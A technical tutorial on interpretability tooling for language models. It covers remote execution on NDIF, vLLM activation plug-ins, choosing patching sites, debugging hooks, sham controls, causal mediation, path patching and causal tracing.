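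The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on a cluster and runs NNsight experiments on them. The researcher gets an access key and adds `remote=True` to a trace. NNsight then sends the inputs and the intervention to the cluster, where the intervention runs alongside the forward pass. NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked with `.save()`. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF splits the weights across many GPUs, runs the intervention on all the parts and gathers the results.

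Running the intervention on the same server as the model avoids moving activations over the internet. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, sends a layer's activations to the researcher's computer, which modifies them and sends them back. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, the residual stream at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B is about 4 megabytes. With NDIF, the researcher can compute the logit difference (the score of one candidate answer minus that of another) on the server and download only 32 numbers. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

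All users of a model on NDIF share one copy of it, and one person's experiment must not affect another's. So NDIF gives users no direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list. A researcher who wants to test a change to the weights can imitate it by overwriting activations in their own run. Anthropic's Garcon lets researchers run arbitrary code on the server, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive.

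Communicating with the NDIF server adds a delay that is roughly the same for models of any size. Larger models take longer to load on one's own machine, but on NDIF the model is already loaded. In tests with models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. For a small model, the delay is a good reason to work locally.

### Closed models

A setter has to run inside the forward pass, so researchers need either the weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them. NDIF therefore cannot offer proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design, because they would run researchers' experiments on their own servers without releasing the weights. A company would still have to decide that outside access is worth the cost and the risk.

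AI companies already work with their own models' activations. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) notes that Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and that Anthropic examines model internals in its pre-release audits. Outsiders can run get-set experiments only on open models unless a model's owner offers them similar access.

### Why fast inference engines hide activations

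Many experiments need thousands of generated answers, for example to test whether a steering vector changes how often a model lies. Hugging Face's library is slow at this. Companies that serve models to many users rely on inference engines such as vLLM, an open-source program that is often several times faster. The methods that make vLLM fast also get in the way of hooks:

- **Continuous batching.** At every step, vLLM combines tokens from all active requests into one long array, with one row per token. The array has no separate axis for prompts, so an index such as `[:, -1, neurons]`, which selected the last token of every prompt in the earlier Llama example, no longer works.
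- **CUDA graphs.** vLLM records the sequence of GPU operations in advance and replays it without going back to Python. A hook is a Python function, so it does not run during a replay.
- **FlashAttention.** As noted earlier, it leaves no stored attention weights for a hook to read.

Researchers can make ordinary hooks run again by switching off CUDA graphs. Running without them is called eager execution. But the CPU then has to launch every GPU operation separately, which loses much of the speed.

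vLLM has recently gained a feature of its own for saving activations. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, it can store the hidden states (the residual stream) from selected layers, but the documented version covers only the tokens of the prompt, not those the model generates. It also offers no way to overwrite anything. ProjectDMX develops a competing tool, DMI-Lib, which captures about 13 times as much data per token in its own comparison.

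### Getting and setting inside vLLM

vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, adds both getters and setters. As Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain, the researcher writes a configuration file that lists the layers, heads or token positions of interest. The plug-in comes with three components, called workers. One saves hidden states, another saves the query and key vectors of the attention heads, and the third adds steering vectors. The saved queries and keys make up for the missing attention weights, since a researcher can recompute the weights from them for a few chosen heads.

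Version 1, described in November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs on by default. It records the reading or steering operation as part of the graph and reserves fixed memory for the results, so the operation runs every time the graph is replayed. An intervention that doesn't fit one of the three workers needs a new worker, or ordinary PyTorch hooks in eager execution.

vLLM-Lens is a similar plug-in, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK government publishes. The researcher adds a request for activations, or a steering vector, to the settings of an individual prompt. One prompt can therefore run with steering while others in the same batch run without it.

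To do this, the plug-in has to work out which rows of the shared array belong to which prompt. Suppose vLLM processes three requests in one step:

| Request | Tokens in this step | Rows in the array |
|---|---|---|
| A, a new prompt | 5 | 0 to 4 |
| B, already generating text | 1 | 5 |
| C, a new prompt | 3 | 6 to 8 |

vLLM keeps a list of the boundaries, here 0, 5, 6 and 9, and a list of request identifiers. vLLM-Lens reads both. If only request C asked for steering, the plug-in adds the vector to rows 6 to 8 and leaves the others alone. At the next step, the rows will be different, because A and C will have started to generate text and new requests may have joined.

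A row number also differs from a token's position in its text. Row 5 might hold the 41st token of request B, because the key-value cache already covers the first 40. An experiment that targets a particular word needs this second conversion too. In *Undercurrent*, a library for running probes on live traffic, Khatri (2026) describes a vLLM extension that maps rows back to token positions within each request.

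Steering one prompt can also affect another that begins with the same text, because an engine can reuse the first prompt's stored keys and values for the second. Blum and colleagues' own system, OrigaMI, does not yet support different interventions on requests that share a stored beginning.

When a model runs on several GPUs, each may compute only part of every layer. vLLM-Lens applies steering on all the GPUs that share a layer, because otherwise they would continue with different values. Reading from one GPU is enough, because they all hold the same residual stream after combining their results.

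### How much speed these tools recover

In April 2026, the vLLM-Lens developers published a benchmark in which they generated 1,000 answers with Meta's OPT-30B on one GPU and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

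It also worked on a model too large for most research code. Evaluating three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, took under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

The vLLM-Lens developers note that they ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had optimised their tool, and they expected the gap with NNsight to shrink. In a provisional test, a newer development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The main drawback of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and writes only the residual stream, so a researcher who wants a particular attention head or neuron has to edit its source code. The current nnsight package still includes a wrapper for vLLM, which makes it the more natural option for working with heads and neurons.

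Two later papers measured how much NNsight slows generation when it runs without vLLM, and their figures seem to disagree. Yu and colleagues found in May 2026 that copying about one activation per layer to the computer's main memory slowed generation by 39% on average with NNsight. With seven activations per layer, the slowdown was 62% with NNsight, 47% with plain PyTorch hooks and 4% with their own DMI-Lib. In July, Blum and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the time per generated token rose by 154% with NNsight, 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with OrigaMI.

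Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Yu and colleagues compared NNsight with Hugging Face's library, whereas Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM, so the latter figure includes the slowdown from giving up a fast engine. Both teams were also testing their own tools. Still, plain PyTorch hooks were nearly as slow as NNsight in Yu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that writing hooks by hand would save little running time.

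A vLLM plug-in can also be slow. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of vLLM Hook, which paused the model to copy activations to the CPU and prevented vLLM from replaying CUDA graphs. Even at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to appear as in plain vLLM. Version 1 changed this part of the design, and Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown during generation.

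Developers of newer tools are trying to combine speed with a wider choice of sites. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announces interp-engine, a library from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. It runs on vLLM by default and can read and write activations at 34 standard points across architectures. In Neuronpedia's own test, interp-engine completed one analysis of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times faster than Hugging Face's library, with the same outputs.

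For most causal experiments, it is most practical to use two tools. Ko and colleagues recommend finding the important sites outside vLLM first, then entering them in the configuration file. Flexibility and gradients matter during the search, so a researcher can run it in NNsight or TransformerLens on a few hundred short prompts, then move to vLLM to test the chosen intervention on thousands of generated answers.

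## Choosing the site and checking that the write took effect

A patching experiment can return a plausible number even if the site was too large to localise anything or the write never reached the model. Python usually raises no error in either case, so the researcher has to choose the site carefully and test the code before trusting a result.

### What each kind of site can show

| Site | What the write replaces | What a change in the output shows |
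|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every position | Everything that later layers receive | Nothing about location |
| Residual stream, one position | Everything the model has gathered at that token so far | Relevant information is at this token at this depth |
| Attention or MLP output | What one half of a layer adds to the stream | This half of the layer contributes |
| Attention head | What one head adds | This head contributes |
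| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | This number matters on this input |
| Direction | The vector's value along one direction | The output depends on this value |

In a standard transformer, a layer receives information about the prompt only through the residual stream. If a researcher overwrites the stream after layer 5 at every position with its values from a source run, all later layers repeat that run's computation and produce its output. The same is true after layer 2 or layer 20, so the result cannot show where the relevant computation happens. The patching example in the TransformerLens documentation demonstrates the syntax by overwriting the whole stream after block 5, but for two prompts of equal length the outcome is known in advance.

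Overwriting one position at a time is much more informative. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a 10-layer transformer without MLPs on number sequences, gave it corrupted sequences, and restored the clean activations at some positions. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction.

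A large effect in the residual stream at some layer may come from earlier layers, because the stream also contains their output. To separate a layer's own contribution from what it inherits, Garg and Beck also patched the attention output before the model adds it to the stream. At uncorrupted positions, each layer's attention contributed about the same amount, while the inherited contribution grew steadily over the first five layers.

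A write that targets a single head has to come before the output projection, the matrix that converts the heads' results to the width of the residual stream. After this step, every number in the vector is a sum over all heads. TransformerLens calls the earlier site `hook_z`, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads there. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes an optional per-head patch that cuts the projected vector into equal blocks. Each block mixes the output of all heads, so this patch would not isolate a single head, though the study's main results use whole attention and MLP outputs instead. Many models also share keys and values between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so overwriting one key-value head affects four query heads.

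A write along a direction leaves the rest of the vector alone. If d is a direction of length 1 and x is the activation, the following write sets the value along d to c:

x ← x + (c − x·d) d

For example, let x = (5, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The value along d is 3. Setting it to 8 adds 5d = (3, 4) and gives (8, 4). The value along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −4.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used such a write on models that ask needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when there is only one draft. They set the value along one direction at the last token of the prompt. In five model families, this turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most 1 case in 74.

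A null result at a narrow site is weaker evidence than one at a broad site, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Removing a single sparse autoencoder feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. It therefore makes sense to start by patching the residual stream by layer and position, and to move to heads, neurons or directions only where that patch has an effect.

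The earlier probe studies suggested that reading activations is a poor guide to where to overwrite them. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, using decoders that translate activations at many sites into predicted words. The components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily the ones where intervening worked best.

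### Aligning token positions

The same word can have different positions in two prompts. Counting from zero, and assuming one token per word, "said" is at position 2 in "The nurse said that" and at position 3 in "The flight attendant said that". A patch that copies the activation at position 2 from the longer prompt to the shorter one replaces the activation for "said" with the one for "attendant".

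The easiest solution is to use pairs of prompts whose tokens line up one to one. Garg and Beck corrupted prompts in four ways but patched pretrained models only on those with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting sentences shifts the positions of all later tokens. Even a misspelling can split one token into several, which comparing the two token lists will reveal.

If the lengths have to differ, the researcher can match positions by role, such as the subject of each sentence. When the subject has several tokens, the last one is the natural choice because it is the only one at which the model has processed the whole phrase. When two robot runs had different lengths, Grant and colleagues overwrote only the 50 positions that hold the planned movements, which exist in both runs, and left the image and instruction tokens alone.

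Copying by index up to the length of the shorter prompt is simpler but riskier. The patching function in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score how good an answer is, works this way. When two answers follow the same question, the inputs begin with the same tokens. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so they are already identical over this shared beginning, and the patch changes nothing there. After that, the patch pairs tokens only because they have the same index. If the source answer is shorter, the patch leaves the end of the base answer unchanged, including the last token, where reward models usually compute the score.

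Batching can also make an index select the wrong token, because software pads shorter prompts with dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, index −1 selects a dummy token in every prompt except the longest, while padding on the left shifts every index counted from the start. Printing the source token next to the base token for a few examples exposes most of these errors.

### Writes that miss their target

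PyTorch runs a module's hook only when the model calls that module. SmolVLA, one of the robot models that Grant and colleagues studied, has the usual layer modules, but its code directly calls the attention and MLP parts inside each layer without calling the layer itself. A hook on the layer therefore never runs, so the researchers hooked the MLP instead.

They tested their hooks with interventions that should change nothing, and the output stayed the same. It would also have stayed the same if the hooks had never run, so confirming that they ran requires a write that should change the output.

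The workaround also affects a comparison in the paper. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them into a run on another task. The robot then followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of cases with the model π0.5, but in only 52.1% with SmolVLA. They attribute the gap to SmolVLA's architecture, but part of it could be because the write replaced the whole stream at the chosen layers in π0.5 and only the MLP output in SmolVLA.

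In the same experiment, a simpler robot model called ACT has a rate of 0%, but its output was bit-identical with and without the write. The paper marks this result as a no-op and draws no conclusion from it. Overwriting even an unimportant activation usually changes a few decimal places of the output, so bit-identical output strongly suggests that the write did not take effect, rather than that ACT resisted the intervention.

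A write can also insert the wrong values. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched the residual stream from runs with a correct answer into runs with an incorrect one, and measured how much of the correct token's logit came back, where 1 means full recovery. For the model StableLM-2, recovery was around 1 or higher at every layer, and averaged 1.38 on control questions. Overwriting every position would give exactly 1, so these values suggested a bug. The source activations came from a list of hidden states whose numbering didn't match the hooked modules, and the code wrote states from near the end of the model into every layer. The corrected code reads the source value from the same module it later writes to, using the same kind of hook.

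Finally, a model can undo a write that worked. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) swapped one concept for another partway through a question in Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same layers four times. Swapping the concept in the second loop alone changed the answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when the swap continued through loops two to four. In the failed trials, the new answer's median rank among all tokens was 7 at the end of the second loop but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth. Reading an activation shortly after the site shows whether a write took effect, even if the final output does not.

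### Generating text with a setter in place

When a model generates text, its first forward pass covers the whole prompt and each later pass covers only the newest token. A hook runs on every pass, so the one from the earlier Llama example would set its three neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt and again at every new token. A researcher may want that for steering, but it is a much stronger intervention than a patch at one position, and it can make the text repetitive or incoherent. Senthil Kumar's hook edits the activation only if it receives more than one token.

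Removing a setter does not undo its effect on later tokens. Suppose a setter changes the output of layer 5 at "nurse" while the model processes the prompt. Layers 6 and above compute their keys and values for "nurse" from the changed stream, and the model keeps them in the key-value cache. Every later token can attend to them, even after the researcher removes the setter.

Inference engines can automatically share the cached beginning of a prompt between requests. If a baseline run reuses the cache from an edited run, it isn't a clean baseline. If an edited run reuses the cache from a clean run, the model doesn't process "nurse" again, so the setter has nothing to change.

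You can test for both by running a short generation with `use_cache=False`. The model then processes the whole text again at every step, so a setter at a fixed prompt position also has to run at every step. The generated text should match the cached version, apart from occasional rounding differences.

### Faults in the surrounding code

| Fault | Symptom | Test or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The code expects a tuple but gets a tensor | Only the first prompt in the batch changes | Run two prompts and check both |
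| A later step overwrites a saved tensor in place | The saved "original" equals the edited value | Save with `.detach().clone()`, since `.detach()` alone makes no copy |
| A hook stays registered | Results depend on the order of the experiments | Rerun an unedited prompt at the end |
| Patching hooks clash with those that collect hidden states | Endless recursion, or outputs that are not numbers | Turn off `output_hidden_states` and check that the logits are finite |

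*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* describes the clash in the last row, which made earlier versions of its code fail silently. Its released code removes each hook in a `finally` block, which Python runs even if the forward pass crashes. In TransformerLens, `remove_all_hook_fns()` does not remove permanent hooks unless the researcher passes `including_permanent=True`.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass, which makes hooks run twice. A getter that adds each activation to a list will record everything twice. Pettyjohn and colleagues set a flag that disables their hooks during recomputation. This is right for getters, but a setter has to run both times, or PyTorch will compute the gradients from unedited activations. Counting how often a hook runs per forward pass reveals the problem.

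Quantised models store their weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes their activations slightly. If the source run uses the full-precision model and the base run uses a quantised one, the patch also carries over this difference. Both runs should therefore use the same version of the model. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, never pools results from quantised and full-precision runs.

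The other is weight preprocessing. Because of the change in TransformerLens 3 described earlier, the same hook name can return different values in old and new code. Comparing predicted probabilities won't reveal this, because the preprocessing leaves them unchanged. The raw logits can differ, because one step shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. A researcher who reuses an old steering vector should compare the activations from the old and new code on one prompt.

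### A short test routine

The function below reads one layer's output, optionally overwrites it, and always removes its hook. It accepts both tuples and tensors.

```python
layer = model.model.layers[10]

def run(inputs, edit=None):
    seen = []
    def hook(module, args, output):
        x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        seen.append(x.detach().clone())
        if edit is not None:
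            x[:] = edit(seen[-1])
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(**inputs).logits, seen
    finally:
        handle.remove()

source_logits, source_seen = run(source)
```

With `base` and `source` as two different prompts of equal length, five runs cover most of the faults above:

| Run | Expected outcome | Likely cause of failure |
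|---|---|---|
| `run(base)` | The unhooked model's logits, and one entry in `seen` | The hook never runs, runs twice or disturbs the model |
| `run(base, lambda x: x)` | The same logits again | The write changes the number format or the wrong tensor |
| `run(base, lambda x: 0 * x)` | Very different logits | The write doesn't reach the model |
| `run(base, lambda x: source_seen[0])` | `source_logits` | The source value comes from the wrong place |
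| `model(**base)` | The original logits | An earlier hook is still active |

The fourth run uses the uninformative patch from the start of this section as a test. The same test works for narrower sites if the researcher overwrites enough of them together to cut every path from the input to the output. For example, patching the embeddings and every attention and MLP output should also reproduce the source run.

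How closely the runs should match depends on the setup. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* requires repeated runs to agree to the last bit. One of its models, Huginn, starts each run from a random state, so the researchers had to fix the random seed. Yu and colleagues found that in compiled models, a hook point alone can cause small rounding differences. Running the unhooked model twice shows how much variation to expect.

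These tests check the write but not the code that scores the answers. Zavattari and colleagues also run the unedited model through their full evaluation and compare its behaviour with earlier records. On OLMo-3, this check revealed a program that didn't stop at the end of the model's turn, so the correct reply "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" and was counted as wrong. The error made the unedited model look worse than it was, which made every intervention look better by comparison.

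### Sham interventions

A sham intervention follows the full experimental procedure without changing the activation. It shows how often the result of interest would occur anyway, which matters most when the outcome is a long generated answer.

Senthil Kumar's study compares Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, on instructions such as "use no commas". Where one mode passed and the other failed, Senthil Kumar patched activations from the passing prompt into the failing run and generated a new answer. This repaired 14 to 58% of the failures on average, depending on the model and the type of instruction.

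According to the templates printed in the paper, the two prompts differ only in the empty thinking block at the end of the version without thinking. The patch covered only the shared part, where both runs should already have had the same values. Attention and MLP patches also repaired failures at rates within 1.2 percentage points of each other. The repairs more likely came from tiny rounding differences that changed how the long answers unfolded. A sham run that wrote back the failing run's own values would have shown how many failures disappear without any transfer of information.

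Ferrara's August 2026 study uses sham runs to test whether language models can tell that someone has altered their activations. The experiment takes an ordinary benchmark question, changes the activations at a site such as the residual stream or an attention head, and asks the model whether anything in its computation changed. The sham runs use the same questions but leave the activations unchanged. If a model answers "yes" in 95% of both the altered and the sham runs, its answers don't show that it can detect the change.

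Ferrara therefore scores how well the answers separate the two kinds of run. The measure is the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs, the result was 0.5007, and none of the eight models did better than chance. (The study also compares each intervention with random changes that disturb the model equally, a control that a later section covers.)

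A null result like this would also appear if the writes had never reached the model. Ferrara rules this out with two checks. A probe on the activations distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara trained to report such changes also classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, in a test using directions that were not in its training data.

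Ferrara also varies how long the hook stays active. In one condition, the setter keeps running while the model reads the question about its own computation. In the other, Ferrara removes the setter just before that question, so any effect has to come through the key-value cache. This separates detecting an earlier change from misreading the question because the setter is still distorting the model's activations. Results were at chance in both conditions, but each condition had only 10 or 12 complete pairs in each of two models, so a modest difference could have been missed.

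## Testing whether a component carries an effect

Once a write works, the researcher has to state the question it should answer. "Does this attention head matter?" is too vague, because a change in the prompt can affect the output through the head, through other paths, or both. Medical researchers face the same problem. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of quitting smoking, which may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. In 1992, Robins and Greenland defined these two parts separately, and causal mediation analysis of language models uses the same definitions.

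### Total, direct and indirect effects

Consider a model with an input x, one component m and an output y:

- m = x
- y = 2x + 3m + xm

Let x = 0 stand for one prompt and x = 1 for another. The term 2x covers everything that bypasses the component, 3m is what the component contributes by itself, and xm is a later step that multiplies the two. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 6. Three comparisons break this change down:

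| Effect | Get | Set | Output | Change from y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nothing | Nothing (just run x = 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Direct | m = 0, from the run on x = 0 | m to 0 in the run on x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect | m = 1, from the run on x = 1 | m to 1 in the run on x = 0 | 3 | 3 |

The direct effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the prompt stays the same but the component takes the value it has under the changed prompt.

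These two effects add up to 5, one less than the total effect of 6. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction term xm, which is zero unless both x and m are 1. This term also explains why two reasonable measurements of m's effect disagree. Restoring m in the x = 0 run raises y by 3, while removing it from the x = 1 run lowers y by 4, from 6 to 2, because both 3m and xm become zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives the same decomposition for activation patching in transformers, where the total effect is the sum of a direct effect, an indirect effect and an interaction.

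Without the xm term, both measurements would give 3. Transformers contain many such terms. In an attention head, for example, the effect of changing the attention weights depends on the value vectors they multiply.

The direct effect also depends on the value at which the researcher holds m. With m fixed at 5, changing x raises y by 7 instead of 2. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), calls this a controlled direct effect. The table gives the "natural" direct effect, measured with m held at its value under the old prompt.

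Papers on language models use these terms in two ways. Some apply them to the effect of a prompt, with the component as an intermediate step, as in the table. Others apply them to the effect of the component itself. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines a component's total effect as the change in output from overwriting it and letting all later components respond, and its direct effect as the change from overwriting it while holding every other component at its original value. Removing m from the x = 1 run therefore measures the total effect of m but only part of the total effect of x.

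### Restoring a component and removing it

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This is the clean run. A similar prompt that leads to a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in", gives the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching between them:

- Denoising gets an activation from the clean run and sets it in the corrupted run. If "Rome" comes back, the component is sufficient to restore the answer.
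- Noising gets an activation from the corrupted run and sets it in the clean run. If "Rome" disappears, the component is necessary to maintain the answer.

In the model above, denoising m gives 3 and noising it gives 4.

"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the corrupted run already contains everything needed for the answer except the identity of the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences that ask for the location of a landmark, so a patch between them can't find components that only detect that the answer should be a place.

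The two directions can also disagree completely. Let a component C compute its output from A and B, both of which are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |

Denoising a single input to an AND gate has no effect because the other input is still corrupted, so a researcher who only uses denoising will miss both inputs. Noising a single input to an OR gate also has no effect, because the other input still works, so a researcher who only uses noising will miss both inputs to that gate.

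This is the interaction term again. With values of 0 and 1, A AND B equals AB, and A OR B equals A + B − AB. The coefficient of AB is 1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate, which matches the difference between noising and denoising in the table. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, interactions in transformers vary in sign and size and indicate a wider range of roles than these two gates.

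Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND structure with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

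Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects the clean head and the clean words. As with a patch to the residual stream, success shows that the relevant information passes through the neuron, but not that the neuron computed it.

Patching components in pairs would reveal both inputs of either gate, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model already form 10,296. Researchers usually patch one component at a time to form a hypothesis, then test it by noising everything outside the proposed circuit at once. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it on the prompts tested.

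### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything that reads the component's output. Suppose a residual stream starts at x, layer 1 adds 2x to it, and layer 2 then adds four times its input. When x = 1, the stream after layer 1 is 3, layer 2 adds 12, and the output is 15. When x = 0, every value is 0.

Setting the output of layer 1 to 0 in the x = 1 run leaves 1 in the stream. Layer 2 then adds 4, so the final output falls from 15 to 5. This drop of 10 combines the effects of two routes from layer 1 to the final output, one through layer 2 and one direct. To isolate the route through layer 2, we keep the output of layer 1 in the stream but give layer 2 an input of 1, as if layer 1 had written nothing. The final output is then 3 + 4 = 7, so this route accounts for 8 of the 10. The direct route accounts for the other 2.

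This is called path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. The example has four routes from x to the output, and setting their copies to 0 one at a time lowers the output by 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Path patching can distinguish structures that look the same under ordinary patching. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

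The method comes from a study of GPT-2 small by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to know how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To measure how one head, the sender, influences another component, the receiver, they used four steps:

1. Run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, and get the activations from both.
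2. Run the original sentence again. Set the sender to its value from the other version, and set all other heads to their original values.
3. Get the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original sentence once more, set only the receiver to this value, and measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every path through them. But the MLPs are not held fixed, so a "direct" path in this study can pass through an MLP.

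With the final logits as the receiver, the largest drops came from three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so the researchers called them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads pushed the answer the opposite way. The researchers then made the Name Mover Heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that steer their attention away from "John". By continuing to work backwards, they identified a circuit of 26 heads. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

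Path patching can also test an existing explanation, such as the one for induction heads. These attention heads continue repeated patterns. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "N", they help the model predict "athan". In the standard explanation, an earlier head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses this record to find the right continuation.

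Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They left the routes it names unchanged and fed random text through the other routes into the induction heads. On their scale, 100% means that the loss (prediction error) on every token stays the same, and 0% means that the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. The standard explanation scored 28.2%, and adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The standard explanation was therefore incomplete even for this very small model, although the score is strict because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

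Testing routes by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an automated search that starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, and repeats this for the components whose connections matter. A search that patches one connection at a time can still miss one of the gates above.

### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing facts

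The best-known use of denoising is an experiment from 2022 on where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their method causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they used three runs:

- In the clean run, they saved all the activations.
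- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer "Seattle".
- In the restoration run, they kept the noise but set one activation to its clean value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at one layer and one token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The MLP and attention measurements restore ten neighbouring layers at a time, as the reproduction by Wu and colleagues shows, so they can't locate a fact in a single MLP.

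Meng and colleagues also held the MLPs at their corrupted values so that they couldn't respond to the restored activations. Restoring the stream then no longer helped in the lowest layers but still helped in higher ones. This suggests that the early activations act through the MLPs in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that these MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. Based on this, they built ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer.

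Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing where a model stores a fact does little to predict which layer is best to edit. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

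One reason for this result may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

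Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Their result doesn't refute the tracing experiment, because tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows which weights can change the answer. But a successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

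*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing a model's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings of the prompt. The effect peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. These are single examples, but they suggest that tracing one prompt is a poor way to choose a layer.

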